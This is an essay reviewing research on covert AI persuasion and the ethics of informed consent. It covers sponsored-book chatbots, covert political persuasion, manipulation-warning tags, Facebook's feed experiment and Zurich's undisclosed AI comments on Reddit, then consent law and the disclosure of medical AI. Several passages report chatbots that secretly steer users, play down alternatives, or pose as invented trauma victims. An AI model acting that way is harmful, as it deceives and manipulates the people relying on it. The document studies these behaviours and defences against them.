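In the search experiment, readers almost never noticed that sponsored books came first, but the ordering also barely affected them, since 22.4% is too close to 20% to distinguish from chance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that re-ranked search results steer people without their noticing. Evidence about feeds is weaker still, because in the best-known feed experiment, researchers altered Facebook users' news feeds in 2012 but did not ask them whether they had noticed anything.

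The persuading chatbots had a large effect, but only 22.3% of the readers who used the ordinary persuading version reported any bias. The chatbots praised the sponsored books and played down the others by adding caveats or describing them briefly and flatly. Conversations with more of this playing down were the most likely to end with the reader choosing a sponsored book. A reader who gets a lukewarm description of a novel cannot know that the chatbot would have been enthusiastic about it if it had been randomly chosen as a sponsored title.

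Some readers changed their minds after learning which titles were sponsored. The researchers let everyone swap their chosen book for a dollar, and between 30% and 39% kept the book. After the disclosure, that share fell by about five percentage points among readers who had talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book. It hardly changed among those who had used the search page.

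Earlier, smaller studies had similar results. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), a shopping assistant subtly steered people's choice between two products in a hypothetical purchase. *LLMAdBench* (2026) cites a study by Tang and colleagues in which 179 people often failed to recognise personalised advertisements in a chatbot's answers, and sometimes preferred answers that did not disclose the advertisements.

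According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, some months after Google added them to its AI-written search summaries. The paper also describes a defence that does not require users to notice the influence. The researchers instructed twelve models to favour a sponsored product, then added short requests an ordinary user might make, such as asking for a table of the options. The most effective request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models.

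### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, and participants had to discuss a topic the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for whatever they liked. After four weeks, the researchers instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.

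Eight weeks of using the covert chatbot moved people's opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero. A single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly about basic income moved opinions in a comparison group by 0.36, about ten times as much. The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade. It raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered an argument. Even among those who did, the estimated effect was 0.068.

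On a five-point scale, users still rated the covert chatbot 0.13 points higher than the ordinary one for "trying to persuade" them and 0.12 points higher for bias. They trusted and used it as much, but were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These average differences suggest that some users noticed the influence, but can't show how many or which ones.

The book experiment and this one seem to conflict on how much an AI system can do unnoticed, but they differ in what was at stake for the person. Every conversation in the book experiment was about choosing a book, and few people have a settled opinion on which unfamiliar novel to read, whereas the voters had a view on basic income and mostly wanted to talk about something else. Concealment weakened the effect in both experiments. It cut the share of readers choosing a sponsored book from 61% to 41%, still twice what chance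 would produce. Covert influence therefore looks more likely to work for a shop than for a political campaign. Velez and colleagues note that their users knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive material, which could have put them on guard.

### Recognising AI, and recognising what it is for

Recognizing that a text or conversation partner is artificial is a separate skill from noticing its influence, and people are not good at it. Jakesch and colleagues wrote in 2023 that readers could barely distinguish the output of language models from human writing. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, people tried to tell AI texts from human ones, some with feedback and some without. Their attitudes towards AI did not systematically predict how well they did. Among those without feedback, people who believed that AI writes grammatically did better. The AI texts contained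 few grammatical errors, so mistakes were a poor sign of AI writing. This pattern did not hold in the group with feedback, and the researchers treat it only as something to investigate further.

Better detection of AI would probably do little to reduce its influence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot argued with people about 60 policy issues. It shifted their attitudes by about 13 points, whether or not they were told they were talking to an AI. When participants were told what the chatbot was for, the shift fell to 6.3 points. They did not simply leave early, but argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

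### Does a warning help?

Several other experiments have tested warnings, with conflicting results. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some of their 3,208 American participants a brief notice that people can instruct chatbots to persuade and that a chatbot may present information selectively. The notice cut the change in beliefs by 48%, plus or minus about 11 points, and did not significantly lower trust in generative AI generally.

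In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants that the writing assistant was biased, but this did not reduce the shift in their opinions. Telling people right after they finished writing did not help either. In the book experiment, the warning and labels together lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points. This difference could be due to chance, but the samples are small enough that the true reduction might be as large as 12 points.

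The differences between the tasks suggest an explanation, though none of these researchers tested it directly. A person warned about a chatbot that argues can look for the weak point in each argument. A writer using autocomplete has no arguments to examine, and she has already judged that she agrees with the words she adds to her own text. Someone choosing a novel has no prior opinion to defend, and may reasonably think that a sponsored book could still be a good one.

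The timing of a warning may also matter. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people might need to see it alongside the biased suggestions. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested this with a chatbot. Their 488 American participants asked for advice on subjects such as managing money, and the chatbot secretly pursued a harmful aim, such as pushing them towards high-risk decisions. Some participants saw a notice after the third reply, and from then on a small tag marked each manipulative message. They could click the tag to see which tactic the message contained. On a scale from 0 to 100, these participants moved 3.3 points towards the belief that the chatbot was promoting, compared with 15.3 points for participants without notices. Even with the tags, participants offered no resistance in about 40% of their messages, and they challenged the chatbot's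 motives in fewer than 5%.

However, the notices were accurate only because the researchers could read the chatbot's plan before it wrote each reply. When two of the researchers separately tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the conversation alone, they agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier agreed with them hardly at all. If people looking for manipulation in a transcript can't reliably agree on where it is, it is unfair to expect ordinary users to spot it during a conversation. In all these experiments, the warning came from someone who already knew about the influence. Outside the laboratory, usually only the company that runs the system knows about it.

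### Is this different from ordinary persuasion?

Mor Naaman, an information scientist who worked on both autocomplete experiments, calls this kind of influence "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News Explores' *Sneaky*. Whether it is manipulation depends on the definition. Susser says that to manipulate people is to "impose a hidden influence on their decision-making process". People make most decisions quickly, using cues in their surroundings, and pay little attention to the software that supplies many of those cues. Susser thinks manipulation damages autonomy because people end up acting for reasons they do not understand and so cannot endorse. It also tends to leave them worse off, because the designers' interests replace their own.

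One objection is that much ordinary persuasion also goes unnoticed. Shoppers rarely realise that slow music is keeping them in a shop, and a friend's tone of voice may sway them more than the friend's words. Some of this influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put food at some height, for example, and the height affects what people choose. If unnoticed influence were enough to invalidate consent, few purchases would be consensual.

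Susser replies that AI can fit the influence to each person's habits and weaknesses, like the cafeteria that rearranges itself for every customer. Jakesch and colleagues point out that anyone can see how a shop has laid out its shelves, but the opinions built into a language model may be hidden from users, policymakers and even the developers. Susser's reply is a good one, but it does not cover every case. The researchers in the book experiment picked the sponsored titles at random, without regard to any reader's weaknesses, and the chatbots still steered most readers towards them.

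A further reply, which fits that case better, is that people can accept influences whose techniques they don't notice, provided they know what the other party is trying to do. A shopper who doesn't notice the slow music still knows that the shop is trying to sell her things and can allow for it, but someone who asks a chatbot for a good novel may take it for an impartial adviser. The experiment on policy issues supports this reply, since people resisted more when they learned the chatbot's purpose, though not when they learned only that it was an AI.

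Jakesch and colleagues note that a language model may favour some opinions by accident, in which case there is no purpose to reveal. A company could then warn its users only if it had measured the slant, and the users could not measure it themselves.

### Effects that one person cannot see

The effect of a system on a person is the difference between what happened to her and what would have happened without it, and she experiences only what happened. In the experiment on social media posts, 45 in every 100 people with the favourable assistant said afterwards that social media is good for society, compared with 35 in every 100 who wrote unaided. One of the 45 could not work out, by thinking about her answer, whether she was among the 35 or so who would have given it anyway. The researchers could not tell her either, because they knew about the shift only from comparing the two groups.

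The same is true of decisions that organisations make about people. Suppose that employers interview 10% of applicants, and that a new AI screen lowers the rate to 8% for one group, say people over 50, while leaving it at 10% for everyone else. An auditor who wants to detect this gap must decide how often to risk being wrong. By the usual convention, the auditor accepts a 5% chance of reporting a gap where none exists, and wants an 80% chance of finding a gap that does. The number of applications needed from each group is then approximately

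(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ (0.10 − 0.08)² ≈ 3,200.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The middle term measures how much the results in the two groups vary by chance. The last term is the square of the gap, so halving the gap would roughly quadruple the number of applications needed. An auditor with the records of a large employer, or of several employers that use the same software, could collect 3,200 applications from each group.

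An applicant over 50 sees only her own results. If she applies once and is rejected, she learns almost nothing about the screen, because her chance of rejection was 92% with it and would have been 90% without it. If she had thought it equally likely that the screen was or was not holding her back, the rejection should raise her estimate from 50% to about 50.5%. If she applies for 100 similar jobs, she should expect eight interviews instead of ten, but an applicant whom the screen did not affect would get eight or fewer about a third of the time by luck. Even if she knew that everyone else's interview rate was exactly 10%, she would need nearly 1,700 applications to detect the difference as reliably as the auditor.

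An applicant who was turned down could not tell from the auditor's finding whether the screen had changed her own result. Out of 3,200 applicants over 50, the screen would leave 256 with interviews instead of 320. If it only took interviews away and never added any, 64 of the 2,944 people who were turned down would otherwise have had an interview. Each of the 2,944 could conclude only that there was about a 2% chance that the screen had made the difference.

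## What does informed consent require, and what happens when people cannot be asked?

An applicant who cannot tell whether an AI screen changed her result might still have agreed to the screening beforehand. Whether she did depends on what consent requires, which doctors and medical researchers have worked out in the most detail. In 1947, the judges who tried Nazi doctors at Nuremberg wrote a code for experiments on people. Its first rule, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential". Researchers have since agreed on several situations in which they may proceed without consent.

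### The elements

The standard analysis of informed consent comes from the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, and has seven parts as Beauchamp and Faden (1995) set it out in the encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent: II. Meaning and Elements*. The patient must be competent, meaning able to understand and decide, and must act voluntarily. The doctor discloses the material information and recommends a plan, and the patient understands both. The patient then decides in favour of a plan and authorises the doctor to carry it out. Authorising is more than complying, so a patient who gives in because the doctor seems to be in a hurry has not authorised the plan.

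Beauchamp and Faden also distinguish two meanings of informed consent. One is autonomous authorisation, in which a person intentionally gives permission for a proposal she substantially understands, without being controlled by anyone else. The other is any approval that satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on the right form. Either can occur without the other. A 15-year-old may understand an operation and want it, yet be too young to give legally valid consent, while an adult may sign a form she hasn't read. Doctors have confused the two. In a 1982 poll of American doctors, only 26% mentioned the patient giving permission when describing informed consent, and most seemed to think of it as explaining things to patients.

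Websites mostly collect institutional consent. Ticking a box beside the terms of service gives the company an approval that may well hold up in court, but it is very weak evidence that the user meant to authorise anything in particular.

### Who decides what people need to know

Doctors cannot tell patients everything, so courts have had to settle who decides what patients should be told. Under the older professional test, a doctor had to disclose whatever doctors customarily disclosed.

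In 1959 Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old clerk-typist at the FBI, had spinal surgery for back pain. The next day he fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. His surgeon, William Spence, testified that paralysis could be expected in about 1% of such operations. He had not told Canterbury about this risk because he thought mentioning it might frighten patients out of surgery they needed. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence replied, "not anymore than any other operation".

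In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the D.C. Circuit ordered a new trial and refused to let medical custom define the duty to disclose. The judges doubted that doctors had any real custom on disclosure, and feared that courts would mistake the absence of a custom for a custom of silence. They also thought that letting the profession set the standard would give doctors a decision that belongs to patients. They held instead that a risk is material when a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely consider it significant in deciding whether to go ahead with treatment.

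The UK Supreme Court did not adopt the reasonable-patient test until 2015, in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*. Mrs Montgomery, who had diabetes, gave birth in Scotland in 1999. Diabetic women faced a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would stick during a vaginal delivery. Her obstetrician did not tell her this because she believed that most women who knew would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests. The baby's shoulders did stick, and lack of oxygen left him with a catastrophic injury. The court also added to the test, following an Australian case in which a woman already blind in one eye had not been warned of a risk to the other. Under this addition, a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would be likely to care about it.

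The Supreme Court added that a percentage alone cannot determine whether a risk is material, and that a doctor does not meet the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by collecting a signature. A patient may decline to hear the risks. A doctor may withhold a risk if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health, but not because she might then choose differently.

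Neither judgment binds a bank or a social media company, but the tests are easy to apply to them. Under the professional test, a lender would have to disclose whatever lenders usually disclose, so if none of them mentioned their software, none would need to. Under the reasonable-person test, a lender would have to disclose what a reasonable applicant would weigh in her decision. She might care a good deal if the software used her shopping records, but hardly at all if it did the same sums as a clerk. The American judges excused doctors from mentioning dangers that people of average sophistication already know, such as infection after surgery. Lenders can't yet rely on that exception, because most people in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey had not heard of software that assesses loans.

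The Australian addition is harder on social media companies than on doctors. A doctor may know little about a patient's private worries, but a company that ranks a feed records what each user lingers over. If its data show that a user has been trying to give up gambling, the company can hardly claim that it couldn't have known she would want to hear why she keeps seeing gambling posts.

### A loan screen and a feed

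Suppose Joan applies for a car loan and software scores her application without her knowledge. That evening she scrolls through a social media feed, not knowing that software orders the posts.

Joan is competent to consent to both, but some users of the feed are not, since the teenagers in the Euroconsumers survey were as young as 12.

Disclosure fails in both cases, even though each company disclosed something. The lender's form asked Joan's permission to check her credit record and "assess" her application. That was true, but many people would picture a person doing the assessing. If the lender chose the word to give that impression, it deceived her without lying, which the Stanford Encyclopedia counts as a breach of informed consent. The social media company explains its ranking on a help page that Joan has never opened.

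Understanding does not strictly require disclosure. The Encyclopedia points out that a patient who specializes in her own disease does not need it explained to her. Similarly, a credit analyst who applied for the same loan would know roughly how lenders score people, and could consent given only a hint that this lender does the same. Joan, a bookkeeper who has never thought about how lenders score people, would need an explanation.

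It is harder to say whether either choice is voluntary. If every lender uses such software, Joan can refuse it only by going without a car. But a lack of good alternatives does not by itself make consent involuntary. The Encyclopedia argues that a rich patient whose only hope is an unpleasant drug can still consent to take it. If Joan knew about the software and applied anyway, her application would probably be voluntary enough. Her use of the feed is harder to defend as voluntary. Beauchamp and Faden require that nobody engineer the outcome of the choice, and the company may rank posts to keep users on the feed. It would then be treating Joan's continued use as consent while using the ranking to produce that use.

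Finally, Joan authorised neither system. She signed to let the lender assess her application, but without understanding that she was permitting software to decide. On the feed, she did nothing she would recognise as giving permission.

The lender could fix most of this by adding a sentence to the form for Joan to read before she submits it. The social media company could not ask her about each of the thousands of rankings in an evening's scrolling, but it could ask for general permission. American researchers have been able to do this since 2018 when they want to keep blood samples for studies not yet planned. Joan would then need to know roughly what the company wanted its ranking to achieve.

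### How much patients understand when they sign

It would be unfair to demand that Joan understand more than medical patients do. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies that tested the understanding of people who had agreed to take part in medical trials, or of parents who had agreed for them.

| What participants had agreed to | Share who understood it |
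|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% |
| The treatment had risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| Some people would receive a placebo | 53.3% |
| Chance decided who received which treatment | 52.1% |

Only 54.9% could name at least one risk, and the figures had not improved in 30 years. The averages also hide wide differences. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies that used questionnaires to test people's knowledge. In a vaccine trial in Mali, 85% of urban participants but only 21% of rural ones understood that taking part was voluntary. In an Argentine study, 51% of patients rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14% had a high level of knowledge.

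Patients receiving ordinary treatment understand it no better. In *Patients’ Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer*, Weeks, Catalano and colleagues (2012) surveyed 1,193 Americans who had chosen chemotherapy for cancers that had spread and that it could not cure. Only 31% of those with lung cancer and 19% of those with colorectal cancer said that a cure was "not at all likely". Some of the others may have known this but not wanted to tell an interviewer. The patients who rated their doctors' communication most highly were the most likely to be mistaken.

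Getting a patient's signature is much easier than making sure the patient understands. In *Surgical informed consent practice and associated factors among adult postoperative patients*, a survey of 310 patients in Mekelle, Ethiopia, 99% said that they or a relative had signed a consent form, but only 15% said that someone had told them about alternative treatments.

Better consent forms improve understanding somewhat. Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, gave 334 American adults one of three forms describing the same stroke trial and asked them to imagine they were considering joining it. Readers of the real 21-page form answered 65.7% of the questions correctly. Readers of a 14-page version in plainer language answered 79.3% correctly, but readers of a three-page version did not do significantly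 better than readers of the original. About 95% of participants felt well informed, whichever form they had read. In a Romanian study, *Understanding Informed Consent*, people averaged 6.81 out of 8 on questions about a standard scenario, so poor understanding is not inevitable.

If about half of trial participants do not understand that chance decided their treatment, a lender need not teach Joan statistics before she can consent to its software. It is fairer to compare whether people know the basic fact that they are in a trial or that software is assessing them. Roughly three quarters of trial participants understood that they were in a trial, whereas, on the Ada Lovelace Institute's figures, at most 24% of UK residents could have known that software had assessed their loan application. Patients often do not understand what they have been told, but consent to hidden loan screening fails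 earlier, because the lender has told applicants nothing about it.

This difficulty extends beyond medicine. In *Disconsents*, Levinson and Pozen (2026) describe a crisis of consent across American law, from online contracts to employment and sexual relations. They doubt that reforming consent rules alone will usually protect vulnerable people.

### When researchers may go ahead without asking

Some research cannot wait for consent, and asking for it would spoil some other studies. The rules for these cases apply only to research, so they do not cover a bank that screens applicants to decide whom to lend to. But they are the most developed rules for dealing with people who have not been asked for consent, and they show what an organisation would have to prove if it were held to the same standard as researchers.

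In the United States, an institutional review board, the ethics committee that approves a study in advance, may waive consent under the Common Rule, which covers most federally funded research on people. The Medical College of Wisconsin's *Waiver of Informed Consent Procedure* lists the four conditions for a waiver in the rule's older version. The Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) revised the rule and added a fifth condition, on identifiable data. The FDA, which regulates American drugs and medical devices, has since adopted five matching conditions for the studies it oversees.

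The rule requires that the research involve no more than minimal risk, measured against the risks of daily life and routine examinations. Someone refused a loan can lose a home. The lender could reply that clerks refused people too, so the software adds only the difference between its mistakes and theirs. That is reasonable, but the lender would have to compare the two sets of mistakes for each group of applicants, and it cannot observe whether the people it refused would have repaid.

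The research must also be impracticable without the waiver. A hidden loan screen fails this test whatever its risks, because the lender is already in contact with every applicant and could disclose the screen on the application form. Agencies that check for fraud have a better case, because telling claimants which details the software flags would teach fraudsters to avoid them. That justifies hiding the details but not the existence of the software.

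Researchers who use identifiable private information must show that they could not practicably do the work without the identifying details. A lender does need to know who is applying. Medical records carry stricter terms under American privacy law. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials, a guide to research methods, researchers who want to use them without permission need a plan to protect the identifying details, a plan to destroy those details as early as possible, and assurances that nobody will reuse the records. A lender that keeps applications to train its next model could not give that assurance.

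The waiver must not harm people's rights or welfare. Where the law lets applicants contest a decision or ask for a human review, those who do not know that software was involved are unlikely to do so, so not telling them would be hard to reconcile with this condition. Lastly, researchers must give people further information afterwards whenever appropriate. Lenders could do this most easily, since they already write to everyone they turn down.

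### Emergencies

The emergency exception allows much riskier research. Since 1996 the FDA has permitted trials on people with life-threatening conditions who cannot consent, such as unconscious victims of car crashes. Existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the experimental one must offer the patient a prospect of direct benefit. There must also be too little time to get a relative's consent, and no reasonable way to identify likely patients in advance. Researchers must consult the communities where the trial will take place and publicise it before it starts and after it ends. An independent committee monitors the results. Researchers must tell the patient or family about the trial as soon as they can, and either may then end the patient's participation.

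Publicity is a weak safeguard in emergency trials. In the 2000s, ambulance crews in several American cities took part in a trial of PolyHeme, a blood substitute for people with severe bleeding. Residents could opt out by wearing a special bracelet, but only if they had heard of the trial. Surveys around emergency trials have generally found that most residents had not. The FDA's rule requires researchers to publicise a trial but sets no minimum share of the public that must have heard of it.

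To qualify, an organisation using AI would have to show that the person could not answer and that delay would be dangerous. Software that looks for strokes in unconscious patients' scans might meet that test, but software that assesses Joan's loan clearly could not. Organisations could still borrow the community consultation. A council that planned to use AI on benefit claims could discuss it with claimants first and publish what it learned. It would have to put effort into publicity, because few UK residents have heard of AI being used on benefit claims.

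Even in emergencies, most people who can answer like to be asked. *Emergency Consent* reports on patients, and relatives acting for them, whom researchers had asked to join trials during a stroke or heart attack. In the stroke group, 92% were glad to have been asked, and 16% would have preferred the doctor to decide and ask them later. In the heart attack group, the figures were 83% and 26%. In a Swedish sub-study, *Patient experience of the informed consent process during acute myocardial infarction*, 68% of heart attack patients wanted researchers to consult them before including them, 5% preferred to be asked afterwards, and the rest were neutral. Patients who refused or died are largely missing from such surveys. Even so, an organisation should not assume that people would rather not be asked.

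### Whole towns and hospitals

Some measures, such as fluoridating a water supply, can only be applied to a group. Researchers test these in cluster trials, in which they randomly assign whole towns, schools or hospitals to one measure or another. In a 2013 trial of ways to prevent infection in intensive care, Huang and colleagues assigned 43 American hospitals, with more than 74,000 patients, each to one of three routines.

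The Ottawa Statement of 2012, the main international guidance on cluster trials, lets an ethics committee waive consent when the study would otherwise be infeasible and the risk is minimal. A hospital manager or town council may give permission on behalf of the institution but may not consent for the people in it.

Anyone deploying AI would have to show that it, too, cannot be applied to one person at a time. The software that ranks X-rays at Joan's hospital comes close to meeting this condition. If it moves her scan up the queue, someone else's moves down, so she would be affected even if a radiographer placed her own scan by hand. The Supreme Court similarly observed in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* that treatment also depends on administrative decisions about resources, which people generally challenge through public law. The hospital's permission therefore carries some weight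 here, though the hospital could still tell patients about the software, as Joan's did with its poster. A lender cannot make the same argument, because it can score Joan's application by hand without changing how it scores anyone else's.

### Telling people afterwards

Psychologists often have to mislead people to study them. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows this only if the study has significant value, no honest method would work, and the researchers do not expect the study to cause pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as feasible, and no later than the end of data collection, and must let participants withdraw their data.

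Salvi and colleagues went further in their experiment with chatbots that promoted sponsored books. They told readers which titles were sponsored and then let them swap. Similarly, a shop that charged Joan £30 extra could write to tell her and offer a refund. To qualify, an organisation would have to tell every person it had misled, by a fixed date, and offer to undo the effect where it could. Without a fixed date, a company could put off the explanation for ever, because a deployment, unlike an experiment, usually has no end.

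Some effects persist after people are told about them. In a study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, participants' opinions stayed shifted even when they were told, right after writing, that the assistant had been biased. A council that received Joan's softened letter would go on thinking she was only mildly annoyed about the bus.

### Facebook's experiment on its users' feeds

In January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week. Software withheld some posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported the results in the journal *PNAS* in 2014. Users who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote, and used negative words slightly more often.

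They wrote that every user had agreed to Facebook's data policy on joining, "constituting informed consent for this research". This is consent in Beauchamp and Faden's institutional sense, and a poor example of it, because Facebook did not list research among the uses of data in its policy until May 2012, four months after the experiment. No user in the experiment authorised it in the other sense. Cornell University, where two of the three had worked on the study, did not put it through ethics review, saying that Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.

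An ethics board might have accepted that the risk was minimal, since the average effect was tiny. But the average does not show how the study affected the few users who might have been struggling that week, and Facebook did not screen for them. It is harder to believe that the study was impracticable without a waiver of consent, because Facebook could have asked for volunteers whose feeds it might adjust for research, without telling them how. It could not have argued that it had to treat users as a group, because it assigned them individually. Above all, it told nobody afterwards. Users found out from the press two years later, and had no way to learn whether they had been among the 689,003 users in the study.

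The bioethicist Michelle Meyer made the best case for Facebook's experiment on its users' moods. The company ranks everyone's feed every day without knowing how that affects their moods, and Meyer thought it strange to object more when it tries to find out. An experiment on a practice can indeed be safer than the practice. But while her argument suggests that the experiment is no more objectionable than the ordinary ranking, it doesn't show that users had consented to either.

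### Zurich's AI comments on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted 1,783 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change their mind. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments. The AI wrote as invented people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, the researchers first used another model to infer the original poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. Users awarded the comments 137 "deltas", the forum's token for a changed mind. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that no one had raised the concern that AI might have written the comments.

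The forum's users had in a sense asked for persuasion, which was the researchers' best argument, but they had asked for it from other people. If a commenter said that he was a rape victim, the user he was arguing with would take that as testimony. She had not agreed to a machine inventing it, and the forum's rules gave her reason to believe that this would not happen.

The researchers also argued that the experiment required unsuspecting users, but the voters in Velez and colleagues' study knew they were taking part in research. Asking for consent makes a study less realistic, but a waiver requires that asking make the research impracticable. A waiver also requires minimal risk, which is doubtful here because the software posed as a trauma counsellor to people who might have experienced trauma themselves.

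The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the members in April. In one of its instructions, the team had told the model that the users had given informed consent. The university said its ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to comply with the forum's rules. The advice was not binding, and the team did not follow it. The university issued the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

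### The duties that consent leaves in place

In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill argue that people expect too much of consent because they treat it as the foundation of medical ethics. In their view, the foundation is the duties people owe one another anyway, such as not to assault, deceive, coerce or exploit. Like Healey, they hold that consent sets aside a particular duty and leaves the others in force. They therefore conclude that formal consent procedures are pointless where there is no duty to set aside.

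Before asking whether Joan consented to the lender's software, it helps to ask which duty the lender would break by using it without her permission. The lender may use a calculator without asking her, and if a scoring program is only a better calculator, as it may be, the lender does not need her consent for that either. It still must not mislead her about how it decides, discriminate against her, or use a program it has not checked, and her signature does not release it from these duties. The Zurich researchers did break a duty, because they deceived people, and only those people could have released them from it.

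Whether the lender broke a duty depends on which duties it had. Someone who believes that people are owed a human judgement on important matters will say that it did, and Manson and O'Neill's account of consent cannot settle whether that belief is correct.

Their view of disclosure also fits hidden systems badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia draws on their book for the argument that patients don't need to be told, or to understand, every risk, as long as they can easily get the information if they suspect abuse. That may be enough for a patient, who knows that she has had an operation and which hospital to ask. Joan doesn't know that the lender used a program, so she wouldn't think to ask about it, even if the lender would have answered readily.

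## Must a doctor tell a patient that AI helped to decide?

Unlike a loan applicant, a patient usually meets someone who could tell her that software was involved. American lawyers and bioethicists disagree about whether a doctor must tell her. Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, set out the question for American law, and courts have done little to answer it since. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Medical Economics (2025) that case law is limited and that informed consent in most cases does not require doctors to disclose their use of AI. She said the exceptions include cases where the patient asks directly or where the AI's role is material to a decision about surgery or treatment.

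### From the scanner to the report

*Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (Rodriguez, 2026), a student article in the *Michigan Law Review*, uses radiology as its main example because most of the AI medical devices that the FDA has cleared are for radiology. Joan's chest X-ray could go through the steps it describes. Software scores the image for urgency and moves it up or down the radiologist's list, which is the step mentioned on the waiting-room poster. The software may also mark part of the image as suspicious. When the radiologist opens the scan, she sees whether it has been marked, and this shapes her first impression. She then writes and signs a report, and Joan sees its conclusion with the radiologist's name below.

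Nothing in the report shows whether the radiologist would have noticed the patch unaided, and she may not know herself.

AI can improve the reading of scans. In a randomised mammography trial that the surgeon Parisien summarises, AI marked suspicious findings and decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 people screened with the AI and 5.0 without it, with no increase in false positives, and their screen-reading workload fell by 44%. A general duty to tell patients about AI therefore can't be based on the software being worse than people.

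### Software as a substitute surgeon

Rodriguez argues that doctors must disclose the use of AI because a non-human judgement is material in itself under the reasonable-patient test from *Canterbury v. Spence*. Courts already treat the decision-maker's identity and role as relevant when a hospital substitutes one surgeon for another, lets a trainee take part, or sends a scan elsewhere for reading. A patient who agreed to let one surgeon operate has not agreed to another, even an equally good one. By the same reasoning, a patient who thinks a radiologist judged her scan should be told that software contributed to the judgement.

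Rodriguez proposes an Algorithmic Disclosure Rule that would require doctors to acknowledge AI once it becomes a "meaningful participant" in diagnosis or treatment. They would not have to explain how it works, let the patient veto it, or offer care without it.

The comparison with surgeons is weaker than it looks, since many patients choose their surgeon and few choose their radiologist. The scan sent elsewhere is a closer match. Rodriguez's rule also gives patients no right to refuse. A patient who hears about a new surgeon can refuse the operation, but the hospital could tell Joan about the software and use it anyway. In Beauchamp and Faden's terms, she would not have authorised its use. She could still act on the information, for example by asking for a second opinion.

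It is also hard to say when software becomes a meaningful participant, because that depends on how much it influenced the radiologist. A hospital could avoid the question by telling patients whenever the radiologist sees the software's mark before forming her own view.

### Why a doctor might not have to say

Hatherley (2025) gives the fullest reply in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, which concerns systems that advise a clinician and do not change after approval. Following Cohen, Hatherley points out that doctors also draw on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and their last 30 patients, and nobody expects them to list these.

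Supporters of disclosure sometimes answer that AI is different because many patients would change their decisions if they knew about it. Hatherley replies that in a homophobic society many patients would change their decisions if they learned their doctor was gay, and the doctor would still have no duty to tell them. That is a good argument against using surveys to decide whether doctors must disclose AI. But the legal test is what a reasonable patient would care about, so the dispute depends on whether it is reasonable to care that software helped.

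Hatherley thinks patients' reluctance about AI is mostly irrational, because people tend to avoid algorithms even when the algorithms outperform people. This assumes that the patient has grounds to believe her hospital's algorithm does so. Donahue, in *AI, Informed Consent, and Fallacious Reasoning*, cites a study by Paige Nong which found that fewer than half of the American hospitals using AI-assisted predictive models checked them for bias. A patient who hesitates because her hospital may not have checked its model for bias is not irrational.

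Another argument for disclosure is that patients have a right to refuse AI, which they cannot use unless they know AI is involved. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm base this right on people's rational concerns about where AI is taking society. Hatherley objects that patients have rational concerns about many things, including the way insurers manage care, but no right to refuse all of them. If manufacturers build machine learning into ordinary MRI and X-ray machines, a hospital would also have to keep a second set of equipment for patients who refuse. This is a strong objection to a right to care without any AI, but a hospital could honour a request for a second reading by a human at much less cost.

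The last argument concerns values hidden in the software. IBM's Watson for Oncology, for example, favoured treatments that lengthen life over those that preserve its quality. Hatherley answers that textbooks contain values too, and that the patient is safe as long as the doctor knows what the software favours and discusses the options properly. But doctors can't correct for a tendency they don't know about. If they do know about it, they should tell the patient about the trade-off, wherever the advice came from.

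### What a notice cannot excuse

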